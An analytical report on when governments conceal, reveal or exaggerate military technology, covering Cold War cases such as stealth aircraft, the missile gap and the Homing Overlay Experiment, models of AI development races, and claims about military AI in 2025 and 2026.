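Green and Long propose two tests for deciding whether to hide or show a capability. The first is whether the state could do the same job another way if it lost the capability, since a state with a good substitute risks little by disclosing. The second is how well the adversary could respond, which depends partly on how expensive and slow a countermeasure would be and partly on whether the adversary's armed forces would adopt it. The case for hiding is strongest when the capability is irreplaceable and the countermeasure is cheap, while the case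 for showing is strongest when a substitute exists and the adversary would respond slowly or badly.

Their Cold War cases fall at different points on these two scales. In the 1960s the United States very successfully tracked the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. Moscow would probably have worried a great deal if it had known, but American leaders kept quiet because they feared countermeasures, such as quieter submarines. A spy ring then gave the secret away, the Soviets took the countermeasures Americans had feared, and the United States needed years to regain some of what it had lost. Of the three cases, this is the best evidence that countermeasures matter, because the secret did get out and the damage was visible.

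CANOPY WING is the extreme case for hiding a capability. According to East German intelligence sources, it was an American electronic warfare programme of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command and control, including control of nuclear forces. The weaknesses it exploited were apparently fairly easy for the Soviets to fix, and they may have done so for their nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. The programme would have been very valuable in a war but useless once the weaknesses were fixed, so both tests favour hiding it. However, the evidence comes from a hostile intelligence service, and the American reasons for secrecy are inferred.

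The United States gained by revealing a capability in 1983, after the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007. Moscow lied about how its forces had downed the airliner, and the Reagan administration exposed the lie to the world by publishing intercepted voice communications of Soviet air defence units. This revealed that the United States was listening. The interception was useful, but the administration gave up little because it had other ways to collect similar information, and the Soviets would have had to pay for new procedures and encryption to stop it. Green and Long add that the Air Defence Forces were slow-moving and powerful enough to resist an overhaul.

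These cases illustrate the tests better than they prove them, because two of the three are extreme cases in which both tests point the same way. The tests do not settle what a state should do with an irreplaceable ability that the enemy could counter only slowly, or with a replaceable one that the enemy could counter at once. A government in that position has to weigh the political gain from disclosure, which can be hard to estimate in advance. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) use the tests to predict that in long peacetime rivalries, states are more likely to signal a secret ability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary's power to respond is in doubt.

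*Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), David Allison and Stephen Herzog's response to the article, complicates this by raising the risk of diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. That risk matters a good deal for AI. An adversary that learns about a capability may copy it instead of countering it, and so may states that were not the intended audience. A disclosure that passes both tests could still be a mistake if it teaches others what to build.

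Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, accepts the main argument but thinks it understates the military disadvantages of secrecy. Holmes, who teaches at the US Naval War College, points out that a weapon its crews never use under realistic conditions will probably perform badly and might not work at all. He also stresses that during peacetime rivalry, allies, neutral governments and voters form opinions about who would win a war and tend to side with the likely winner. Hiding a weapon from the enemy also keeps these groups from taking it into account.

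Secrecy also hampers planners inside the government. Green and Long describe classified war games in which many of the players are not cleared for the relevant special access programmes. The organisers tell them only that some capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Very few people can see all of a country's secret capabilities at once, and most of them are senior and busy, so it is hard for anyone to judge whether a given capability is replaceable, which is half of what the framework requires.

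### Stealth: showing the effect and hiding the method

The United States partly escaped the trade-off between hiding and showing a capability with stealth aircraft, whose shape and materials make them hard to detect by radar. American research on stealth began in the open and was classified later, as Mahnken notes, which is the shift the secrecy argument describes. In the 1980s Washington wanted Moscow to believe that stealth worked but not to learn how.

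Green and Long reconstruct the method from partly unclassified sources. French intelligence had obtained the Farewell Dossier, a set of documents that revealed most of the KGB's effort to collect Western technology, so the Americans knew what the Soviets were looking for. In 1986 a US Air Force officer helped catch a Soviet air attaché who was seeking information about stealth. One of the main architects of the CIA's deception campaign, citing unclassified sources, later wrote that the Pentagon had put out misleading information about stealth aircraft. Green and Long think the false material probably contained enough truth to convince the Soviets that the threat was real.

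In 1988 the CIA judged that Soviet knowledge of American stealth had helped Moscow to anticipate threats and possibly to focus its research, but it found no evidence of a working Soviet counter to stealth. That could mean that the deception succeeded, that the problem was hard to solve, or that the CIA had not found the Soviet programme. There is also no direct evidence that the partial disclosure strengthened deterrence, and the two authors say only that it may have.

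Holmes argues that a government can often reveal what a military tool lets it do while hiding the tool's technical details. A navy might prove that it can hit ships from a long distance but say nothing about the sensors that guide the missile. He gives China's modern destroyers as an example. They look like American ships of the same type, and Chinese specialists encourage the comparison, but outsiders cannot inspect the electronics in peacetime.

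Appearances can also mislead unintentionally. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, in plain view, while American ships stored missiles inside their hulls. The American design was much better but looked less impressive.

A state can sometimes show what a capability does while hiding how it works, but some demonstrations reveal the method. For example, an attack that exploits a software flaw often leaves traces on the victim's machine, and an engineer who finds them may be able to work out the flaw.

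### Revealing a weapon to provoke a response

Green and Long treat the adversary's response as the drawback of disclosure, but Mahnken points out that a government may also disclose a capability to provoke that response. He distinguishes standard programmes, which governments start in public, from classified ones, which delay the adversary's reaction. Selective disclosure aims to cause a reaction, preferably a wasteful one. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online journal of military affairs, gives the example of American spending on bombers, which exploited the Soviet military's heavy emphasis on air defence.

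Mahnken offers five things to consider before revealing an ability:

- how much the competitor thinks the ability matters;
- how the competitor's bureaucracy will react;
- how quickly the competitor can counter it;
- how much effort the counter will take;
- how easily the state that reveals it can take the next step.

The third and fourth overlap with Green and Long's question about countermeasures. The last is close to their question about replacement but concerns future capabilities, since a state that already has a successor in development loses little by revealing the current model. The other two are about psychology and organisation. A competitor will not respond to a capability it considers unimportant, however good it is.

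He also lists ways to do it. A government can reveal a weapon it has already deployed, which makes competitors wonder what else it has. It can show a new use for an old weapon, such as firing long-range anti-ship missiles from a B-2 stealth bomber. It can advertise a "dead end", a technology its own engineers have abandoned, in the hope that competitors will spend money on it. It can also hint at an ability that does not exist. His case studies include two stealth aircraft, the F-117 and the B-2, and the Homing Overlay Experiment, a programme of missile-defence tests.

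Deciding what to hide or reveal requires knowing the adversary well. Mahnken admits that the United States understands China and Russia less well today than it understood the Soviet Union late in the Cold War. A government that guesses wrong may provoke its rival into building something useful. Leaders also don't always make the decision themselves. Sometimes the outcome follows from purchasing procedures, classification guides and habit, and the communities involved in a weapons programme want different things. This is another reason not to treat secrecy as a sign that a capability is valuable.

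In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, described the Pentagon's policy: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." He added that the defence budget contained many things that officials did not discuss. His statement does not cover how officials decide which weapons to reveal and which to conceal.

### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Leaders have time to plan disclosures during a long rivalry, but in a crisis they may have only days. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu built a mathematical model of a confrontation between two great powers and found three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense.

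The first case for showing a capability is a large gap in strength that the weaker side has not recognised. The stronger state reveals the weapon instead of applying military pressure, and the weaker one recalculates and backs down. This fails if the weaker side's intelligence service does not notice or understand the weapon, so the paper recommends that diplomats and public statements accompany the display.

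In the second case, the two states are about equally strong and one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders face economic decline or trouble at home and feel they are already losing. The other state reveals a weapon to remind those leaders of the danger. If China were blockading Taiwan for such reasons, the United States might demonstrate a hidden technology instead of sending aircraft carriers. The display is meant to give the two sides time to negotiate.

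A third reason to show a capability is a bad performance in another war. Western governments watched Russian forces struggle in Ukraine and lowered their estimates of Russian strength. Jensen and colleagues therefore expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States in the coming years. By the same reasoning, if Beijing thinks that recent wars have made American forces look weak, it has less reason to reveal its own capabilities, and it can keep modernising without giving the Americans a reason to invest in countermeasures.

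The report uses a formal model partly because the historical record is poor. Most states conceal or exaggerate their power, so the known cases are a biased sample. A model avoids that bias but depends on assumptions about how leaders react. The recommendation for dealing with gamblers looks fragile for this reason. A leader who ignores the existing balance of power might ignore a new weapon too, or might attack before the other side can deploy more of them. The report warns that pressure to reveal can trigger escalation or give the adversary time to prepare.

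### Applying the tests to AI

Green and Long wrote about submarines, radio intercepts and aircraft. The table applies their two questions to four kinds of military AI. The answers are this report's inferences from the general properties of each technology, not from Green and Long or from evidence about real programmes.

| AI capability | Could the owner replace it? | Could the adversary counter it? | Clandestine capability? | What the tests favour |
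|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability found by AI | Sometimes, if the AI keeps finding others | Yes, quickly and cheaply, with a patch | Yes | Hide the flaw |
| Targeting model | Often, by retraining, if the data are available | In part, with decoys and camouflage | Partly | Show that it works, hide what it looks for |
| Drone swarm | Yes, by building more | Slowly, unless the control links are known | Mostly not | Show the swarm, hide the links |
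| General model that speeds staff work | Yes, with another model | Hardly at all, though it can copy the idea | No | Little reason to hide the model |

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an attacker in. It is the purest clandestine capability of the four, because a software company can remove it with one update. But the ability to find vulnerabilities survives disclosure. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) describes how the company published summaries of the model's performance but sent details of unpatched flaws privately to the people who could fix them. Anthropic's aim was defence, but it made the effect public and kept the method private, much as the Pentagon did with stealth. An AI that finds many flaws also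 changes the replacement test, since an intelligence agency with hundreds of them can easily do without one.

A targeting model picks out likely targets from images and other data. A state can safely admit that it has one, because that fact alone tells an enemy little about how to defeat it, but an enemy who knows the training data, or which features the model relies on, can design decoys. The owner can retrain the model on pictures of the decoys, so a leak might set it back by weeks, rather than the years lost to the submarine leak. How quickly it recovers depends largely on whether it can get fresh data during a war.

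A drone swarm would still be dangerous to an enemy who had watched many demonstrations of it. But if the drones depend on particular radio signals to coordinate, an enemy who knows the signals can jam them. A state would therefore gain by flying the swarm in public while keeping secret how the drones communicate.

A state gains almost nothing by hiding a general model that drafts orders, summarises reports and checks supply plans, because no enemy countermeasure stops a staff officer from working faster. Disclosing it would do little to deter anyone either, because there is nothing dramatic to demonstrate. As with o3 at Los Alamos, the secrets are in what the staff give the model.

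This last case fits badly with the claim that strategic value leads states to keep technology secret. A model that makes an entire defence ministry more productive might be worth far more than any single vulnerability, yet the two tests give the least reason to hide it. A better reason to hide it is that a rival could adopt the methods behind it, such as more efficient training, even though it could not counter them. *Dual Use Deception*, an article on arms control, adds that when a technology is deeply integrated into both military and civilian life, showing it to another state can expose other abilities. General-purpose AI seems to be integrated in this way, so a government might reasonably hide how it builds or adapts a model while admitting that the model exists.

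### What hiding does to a race

The theories above mostly assume the weapon is finished. Secrecy also affects states that are still building one, because each decides how many corners to cut partly by guessing how close its rival is to finishing.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology, such as an advanced AI system. Each state starts with a research capability, a number drawn at random from a known range. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow the work, so a state's performance is its capability minus its safety. The better performer is more likely to win the race. The winner uses the technology, which works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hits both states equally.

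A state scores 1 if it wins and the technology works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If its rival wins safely, the state scores 1 minus "enmity", a number for how much it minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a safe win by the rival is as bad for the state as a disaster.

The chance that state *i* beats state *j* is e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)), where *k* is performance and *m* is "decisiveness". When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20. A low *m* represents early research, when nobody knows which efforts will succeed.

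The comparison covers three conditions. When capabilities are unknown, a state does not know even its own. When they are private, it knows its own but not its rival's. When they are public, each state knows its own and its rival's.

A small example shows why disclosure can help or hurt. Suppose the better performer always wins, enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and our state has a capability of 1.2. If capabilities are private, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability, or 0.6, which means a 40 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. It makes this choice whatever the rival's actual capability.

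If capabilities are public and the rival has a capability of 1.0, it abandons all precautions to catch up and performs at 1.0. Our state has to match that, which leaves only 0.2 for safety and raises the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. But if the rival's capability is 0.2, it performs at only 0.2 even without precautions. Our state can then take every precaution and still stay ahead, and the risk falls to zero. Publicity therefore makes the race safer when one state is far ahead, but more dangerous when the two are close.

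In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) had already studied the version in which the better performer always wins, with any number of teams. For two teams with the numbers above, their formulas give an average risk, over all possible pairs of rivals, of zero when capabilities are unknown, 33 per cent when they are private and 42 per cent when they are public. They concluded that information is dangerous. But even in their model, the ranking of private and public depends on the assumptions. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk is 56 per cent when capabilities are private and 42 per cent when they are public.

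Emery-Xu and colleagues found that luck weakens the case for secrecy further. When luck plays a large part in who wins, cutting corners gains a state little even against a close rival, so public information is safer than private information. Secrecy about a rival's position reduces risk only in highly decisive races, where luck matters little. Complete ignorance, in which states don't know even their own capabilities, is always at least as safe as private knowledge, but a government can hardly choose it.

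The historical support for the model is thin. The paper offers one episode for each of its four combinations of secrecy and closeness. After the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had let drift, and the United States launched its first satellite the following January. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Both episodes fit the model, but four chosen examples cannot test it, and South Africa may have avoided a race more because no nearby rival had the means to compete than because of secrecy.

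*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a more direct test of this behaviour. Its main claim is that players who fall behind are driven to develop unsafely. Each player represented a technology company competing with one anonymous rival. In each of at least five rounds, players could develop safely or unsafely, and whoever had taken the most steps at the end won. The laggard in the two-state model behaves the same way, though players in a short game have far less to lose than a government does.

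Unlike these models, Ding's lets a laboratory choose whether to publish proof that it has found something dangerous. The warning helps defenders, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory is advanced. Advanced laboratories lose most when a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In one case worked out from his formulas, 75 per cent of the laboratories that find a danger are advanced. These warn the public 6 per cent of the time, the others 18 per cent, and the competitor speeds up after 60 per cent of warnings. Only half of the published warnings then come from advanced laboratories, so outsiders who judged the state of the technology from public warnings would underestimate it.

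Secrecy looks worst when rivals are trying to slow down together. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below the companies' maximum. Once the leading company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. If the danger is high enough, neither company wants to race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back together, and when they hold back, each does so because it expects the other to speed up otherwise.

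That restraint weakens when a company's progress becomes visible only after a delay, as with an undisclosed model that staff use internally. A company can then race for the whole delay before anyone reacts. If *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the maximum, and *L* is the length of the delay, a company that cheats gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). With safety research at half the maximum speed and a delay of six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. A longer delay therefore makes cheating more tempting.

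This does not contradict the earlier models, because they cover a different situation. In the 2013 and 2023 models, each side chooses its precautions once, so learning that a rival is close can affect only that choice. In the 2026 model, the companies keep watching each other and can also use what they learn to enforce a bargain. Armstrong and his co-authors note in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust and make agreements harder to reach. Hiding may therefore calm two close rivals who have no prospect of an agreement, but it harms those who could reach one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, track their internal research. They think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where an evaluator would need access to the military programmes that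 each government most wants to hide.

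## When have governments exaggerated their military technology?

Governments have exaggerated their military technology in several documented cases, and outside observers often made the exaggeration much worse. In 1960 American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 50 to 200 long-range missiles on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961 they cut their estimate to between 10 and 25. Soviet leaders had lied about their missiles, and the agencies had made errors of their own.

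Overstatements can come from four sources. A government may bluff a rival, for the reasons given in the previous section. An armed service may exaggerate an enemy's weapons, or its own, to win money from the legislature. A company may oversell a product it wants the government to buy. And analysts may overestimate an opponent without anyone meaning to deceive them. Outsiders usually see only the inflated claim, and it can take decades to learn which source it came from.

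### The bomber gap

At an air display in 1955 the Soviet air force showed off its new heavy bomber, which Western governments called the Bison. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates, what seem to have been the same ten aircraft flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so that there appeared to be at least 20. Analysts made their usual allowance for aircraft that were not fit to fly and concluded that the Soviets might have 40. The Soviets probably had only the ten.

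The trick doubled the number, and the analysts doubled it again by applying their own rule of thumb. In July the Soviets displayed a second new heavy bomber, the Tu-95, and American estimates of Soviet production stayed much too high until the end of 1957. By 1958 further analysis had made the estimates roughly accurate. The Soviets built fewer than 100 Bisons. They apparently never thought much of the aircraft and decided to concentrate on missiles.

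### The missile gap

The Soviet government announced on 26 August 1957 that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Six weeks later it launched Sputnik. Both achievements were real, but the missile was too unwieldy to be a good weapon, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, nevertheless said in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. That June a CIA paper stated the claim as fact, according to a study reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the episode.

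In Fearon's model, rivals ignore boasts that carry no risk or sacrifice for the state making them. Khrushchev's boast probably succeeded for two reasons. Sputnik had already shown that Soviet rockets worked, and an exaggeration of a real capability is harder to dismiss than an invention. Foreigners also could not travel to most of the places where missiles might be.

The American agencies disagreed on how many Soviet missiles to expect. The table gives their 1960 forecasts, which a CIA official summarised in *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the revised figures from September 1961.

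| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs on launchers | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The Air Force stood to gain the most from a large Soviet threat, and it gave the highest forecast. Bird and Bird think the services sincerely believed their forecasts, which would affect their shares of the defence budget. The low Army and Navy forecast would have suited those services too, since a smaller Soviet force weakened the Air Force's claim on the money. But self-interest cannot explain all the overestimates, because the CIA was not competing for missile money and its forecast was still at least six times too high.

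Politics made the error harder to correct. People with access to intelligence leaked the alarming parts to President Eisenhower's opponents, who used them against his administration. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, could have provided better evidence, but Eisenhower stopped its flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the dispute because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control.

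To settle the question, American intelligence needed photographs of enough of the Soviet Union to show that it had few missile sites. Corona, the first American spy satellite programme, provided that coverage. Its first fully successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. As more pictures arrived in 1961, photo interpreters found that many suspected sites were not missile sites or that construction had barely begun. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that spring that Khrushchev was bluffing.

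*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (State Department, 1961) gives the new estimate of September 1961. It reports good coverage of somewhat more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and its upper figure of 25 allows for missed sites. It also confirms that the Soviets had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. This was a powerful force, but it could not reach the United States, the country Khrushchev was trying to impress.

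By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the United States was ahead in ICBMs. After the Soviet successes of 1957 it had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. Nobody knows how much Khrushchev's later boasts added to that effort, but they are very unlikely to have slowed it.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The US Army planned a deception of its own in 1983. Earlier missile defences had relied on nuclear explosions because they could not aim precisely enough to hit an incoming warhead. The Homing Overlay Experiment tested whether an interceptor could destroy a warhead by colliding with it. In each of four tests, the Army launched a mock warhead from California towards Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. About twenty minutes later, once radar at Kwajalein had picked up the target, the Army fired the interceptor. The interceptor steered itself with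 a heat sensor and opened a net of metal spokes thirteen feet across just before impact.

The first three tests failed to hit the target. The fourth succeeded on 10 June 1984, at a closing speed of more than four miles a second. In 1993 The New York Times published an accusation that the Pentagon had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary of the story, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, scientists on the project said the aim was to secure hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress. Former officials said that Caspar Weinberger, then defence secretary, had approved a deception programme. Weinberger would neither confirm nor deny it.

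Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), its audit agency, to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that there had been a plan to make near misses look like hits, to mislead the Soviet Union and influence arms control talks. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target afterwards, but GAO found that it did not interfere with the interceptor. Records of the fourth test showed a real collision, not an explosion staged on the target, and the interceptor found the target with its own heat sensor.

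GAO therefore rejected the main accusation. But it also found that the Pentagon had made the target easier for the heat sensor to see, because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. The Pentagon had not told Congress about this change or about the deception plan. GAO considered the change reasonable and concluded that the Army had not misrepresented the result. That conclusion seems generous, because members of Congress were deciding whether to pay for a much larger missile defence programme and could not judge how much a hit proved without knowing how easy the target had been to see.

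*The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in the Army newsletter *The Eagle*, reports GAO's finding that a radio beacon on the target could not have guided the interceptor, but it does not mention the deception plan.

Suppliers can also exaggerate how well a test went. In June 1997 Boeing and its subcontractor TRW tested a sensor meant to tell warheads from decoys, without trying to hit anything. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) records that the companies reported some abnormalities in the sensor but said the test had met its main objectives. Fox News' *GAO*, a news story on the findings, reports that the auditors concluded the companies, the Pentagon and a review team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had all exaggerated the test's success. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the hardware had not been part of the programme for more than four years. The reply did not address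 the charge of exaggeration, but it shows that the audit came years after the hardware was dropped.

Some claims about military technology remain disputed. After the 1991 Gulf War, GAO questioned how well expensive guided weapons had performed, and one of its staff told The New York Times that "lies were told" to sell the next generation of them. *GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, replied that the Air Force had needed only 2.2 bombs per target, compared with 176 in Vietnam. The magazine's publisher is an association that campaigns for the Air Force, and the GAO employee was anonymous, so neither is an ideal source.

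### Iraq before 2003

Iraq is the usual example of a government that pretended to be more dangerous than it was. By this account, Saddam Hussein had got rid of his chemical and biological weapons but left some doubt about it to frighten Iran, and the United States took the bluff seriously and invaded. Part of this account is well established. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed" in 1991, as the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) sets out. It also found that Saddam wanted to rebuild that capability once international sanctions ended, mainly because of Iran.

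The evidence for a deliberate bluff is weaker. Charles Duelfer, who led the survey group, said in 2004 that Saddam had wanted the world to think he had more weapons capability than he did (PBS, 2004). Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he feared an Iranian invasion, and one Iraqi general called the policy "deterrence by doubt".

Helfont (2023) argues in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that this account is wrong. Historians have searched millions of pages of captured Iraqi records without finding such a strategy, and the general later withdrew the phrase, saying that Western press reports had influenced him. Iraq had publicly denied having such weapons for a decade. In a closed meeting in the late 1990s, Saddam told his officials the same thing: "We have nothing; not even one screw."

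Helfont and other historians trace the confusion to an earlier lie. Iraq hid some weapons from United Nations inspectors after the 1991 war, was caught, and then destroyed the rest in secret without keeping records, so it could not later prove that it was telling the truth. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) describes how both further admissions and continued denial made it less likely that sanctions would end. The inspectors also wanted access to the agency that had run the concealment, which also protected Saddam against coups. He refused, and analysts in Washington took this as a sign that he was still hiding weapons.

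American officials read other evidence in the same way. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the United Nations with intercepted messages in which Iraqi officers ordered a site cleaned before an inspection. Iraqi records later showed that the officers were worried about traces left by a programme that had ended long before.

The archives are better evidence than the interviews, because the prisoners had reason to shift blame. But the archives are not conclusive, since Saddam gave many orders by word of mouth and officials seem to have burned some of the files on security policy. Helfont's claim that Saddam consistently told his subordinates the truth is also hard to reconcile with the survey group's finding that many members of his ruling council were surprised to hear, in late 2002, that Iraq had no such weapons. On balance, this looks mainly like American error about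 an opponent who had lied before, not a successful bluff.

Saddam's own scientists and officials oversold weapons projects to him to win his support, and he ordered the military industry to pursue them. None of the projects involved weapons of mass destruction. In late 2002 his son Qusay told him that Iraq was ten times stronger than in 1991. The minister in charge of military industry said it was a hundred times weaker, and Qusay was angry with him.

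### Claims about military AI in 2025 and 2026

Exaggerated claims about military AI are harder to document than those about missiles, because outsiders seldom have test results to compare them with. The best evidence comes from the United States, where GAO can question Pentagon officials and publish its findings.

The Pentagon's AI projects are supposed to follow its guidelines for "responsible AI". In October 2026 GAO reported that officials working on AI weapons and other projects said the projects did not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The work GAO surveyed included weapons for defeating camouflage and recognising targets. The Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon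 AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). These findings show a gap between what the Pentagon promises about its development process and what its staff do, but GAO did not test accuracy, and the findings do not show that any weapon performs worse than advertised.

Ukraine has produced some of the most widely repeated performance figures. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to a target hit it 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for manually controlled drones. Such a large gain is plausible, since jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone just before impact. But no public trial seems to have compared the two kinds of drone on similar targets under similar jamming, so better crews or easier targets could explain part of the gain.

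Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. These figures come from the system's developers and cover only speed. A commander would also need to know how often the assessments were right, and no independent test of that seems to be public.

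Users of Israel's military AI have at least described how it performs. The Israeli military told the Associated Press, for an article published in February 2025, that AI tools made its intelligence work more accurate. An intelligence officer told the agency about mistakes caused by faulty machine translation of Arabic, including one in which the system confused a phrase about payment with part of a grenade launcher. Both statements could be true, because a system can make serious mistakes and still make fewer than the people it replaces. Settling the matter would require error rates with and without the AI, which the military has not published.

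In each of these cases, an interested party claimed more than the public evidence supports, but none is a proven lie. This is a weaker finding than the one GAO reached about the 1997 sensor test.

### Why AI is easy to overstate

An AI system may do worse in war than in a demonstration, because its owner usually chooses the conditions of the demonstration and an enemy chooses many of the conditions in war. American missile defence tests have had this problem for decades. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a US advocacy group, points out that in intercept tests the defenders know in advance what the warhead and decoys will look like. A real attacker could disguise the warhead and release dozens of balloons, so the tests do not show that the system can pick out the warhead. A test of a targeting model has the same weakness if the vehicles in it are like those the model was trained on.

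Even an honest accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose a model correctly identifies 95 per cent of missile launchers and 95 per cent of other vehicles. In a demonstration with equal numbers of each, 95 per cent of the vehicles it flags as launchers are launchers. Now suppose it scans 10,000 vehicles in a war zone, of which 100 are launchers. It flags 95 of the launchers, but also 5 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is 495. Only about one flagged vehicle in six is a launcher, even though the model is still 95 per cent accurate.

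Small demonstrations can also make a system look more reliable than it is. A system that works three times in four will succeed in all ten trials of a demonstration about once in every 18 demonstrations, and a supplier who runs many can show the best one.

Secrecy then removes the usual ways of correcting an exaggeration. Analysts could correct claims of a missile gap because missile sites are large, fixed and visible in photographs. Satellites can find a data centre, but their photographs do not show how often the model inside is wrong. Outside researchers cannot test a model on a classified network, and the officials who can test it may belong to the programme that wants more money. Planners who train in the classified war games that Green and Long describe, where secret capabilities are assumed to work, could come to depend on an AI system that nobody has tested realistically.

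Some governments may also exaggerate their AI on purpose. Mahnken suggests exaggerating abilities in areas of science that rivals understand poorly, and AI is one. He also warns the United States against paying to counter Chinese or Russian abilities that look "too good to be true".

### When officials play a capability down

Governments also understate their military technology, sometimes unintentionally. During the missile gap debate, American newspapers reported failed rocket launches and predicted more while several missiles in development were succeeding, so the public thought the United States was behind when it was probably ahead. Deliberate silence also makes capabilities look smaller, as with the submarine tracking of the 1960s.

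Officials have reasons to play down military AI in particular. Voters and foreign governments may object to machines choosing targets, so a defence ministry benefits from describing a system as an aid to human analysts, even if those analysts rarely overrule it. Staff who rely heavily on a model may not want to say so after a mistake. An AI company whose model is more advanced than its competitors suspect may also prefer to keep quiet, as Ding's model of safety warnings predicts.

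Silence can also make a weapon look stronger. When the Pentagon said nothing about the warmer target in the 1984 test, the interceptor looked better than it was. A ministry that admits to having a targeting model but withholds the model's test conditions has the same advantage, because the public hears about the successes but cannot judge how hard they were.

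## Is classified AI ahead of the AI the public can buy?

Classified general-purpose models are probably not ahead of the ones the public can buy. Those on US classified networks in 2026 come from companies that also sell AI to the public, and government users have often received them later than paying customers did. A government lead is more plausible in narrower work that outsiders can barely see, such as recognising objects in secret satellite images or breaking into foreign computers.

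### What the White House ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to adapt commercial or open-source AI to their needs. They may use customised versions or build their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

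Trump also gave the agencies 120 days to speed up their purchasing so they could acquire the most advanced models from several suppliers. The stated purpose was "closing the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have. He would have had little reason to write that if he thought his officials already had better models than the public. But he had a political motive for describing a gap, since he blames earlier administrations in the same document for slowing the adoption of AI. The order also concerns the workforce as a whole, and a small team could have a secret model without most of that workforce knowing. Trump also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum, so part of the policy is secret.

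Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, reads the memorandum as an attempt to manage dependence. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, which he wrote with Horowitz, describes a government "unable to outbuild the frontier" that relies on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. Nguyen's view counts for more than an outsider's because he worked at an agency that would be a natural place for a secret model, but a former official could not reveal such a model if he knew of one.

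### Classified networks and GenAI.mil

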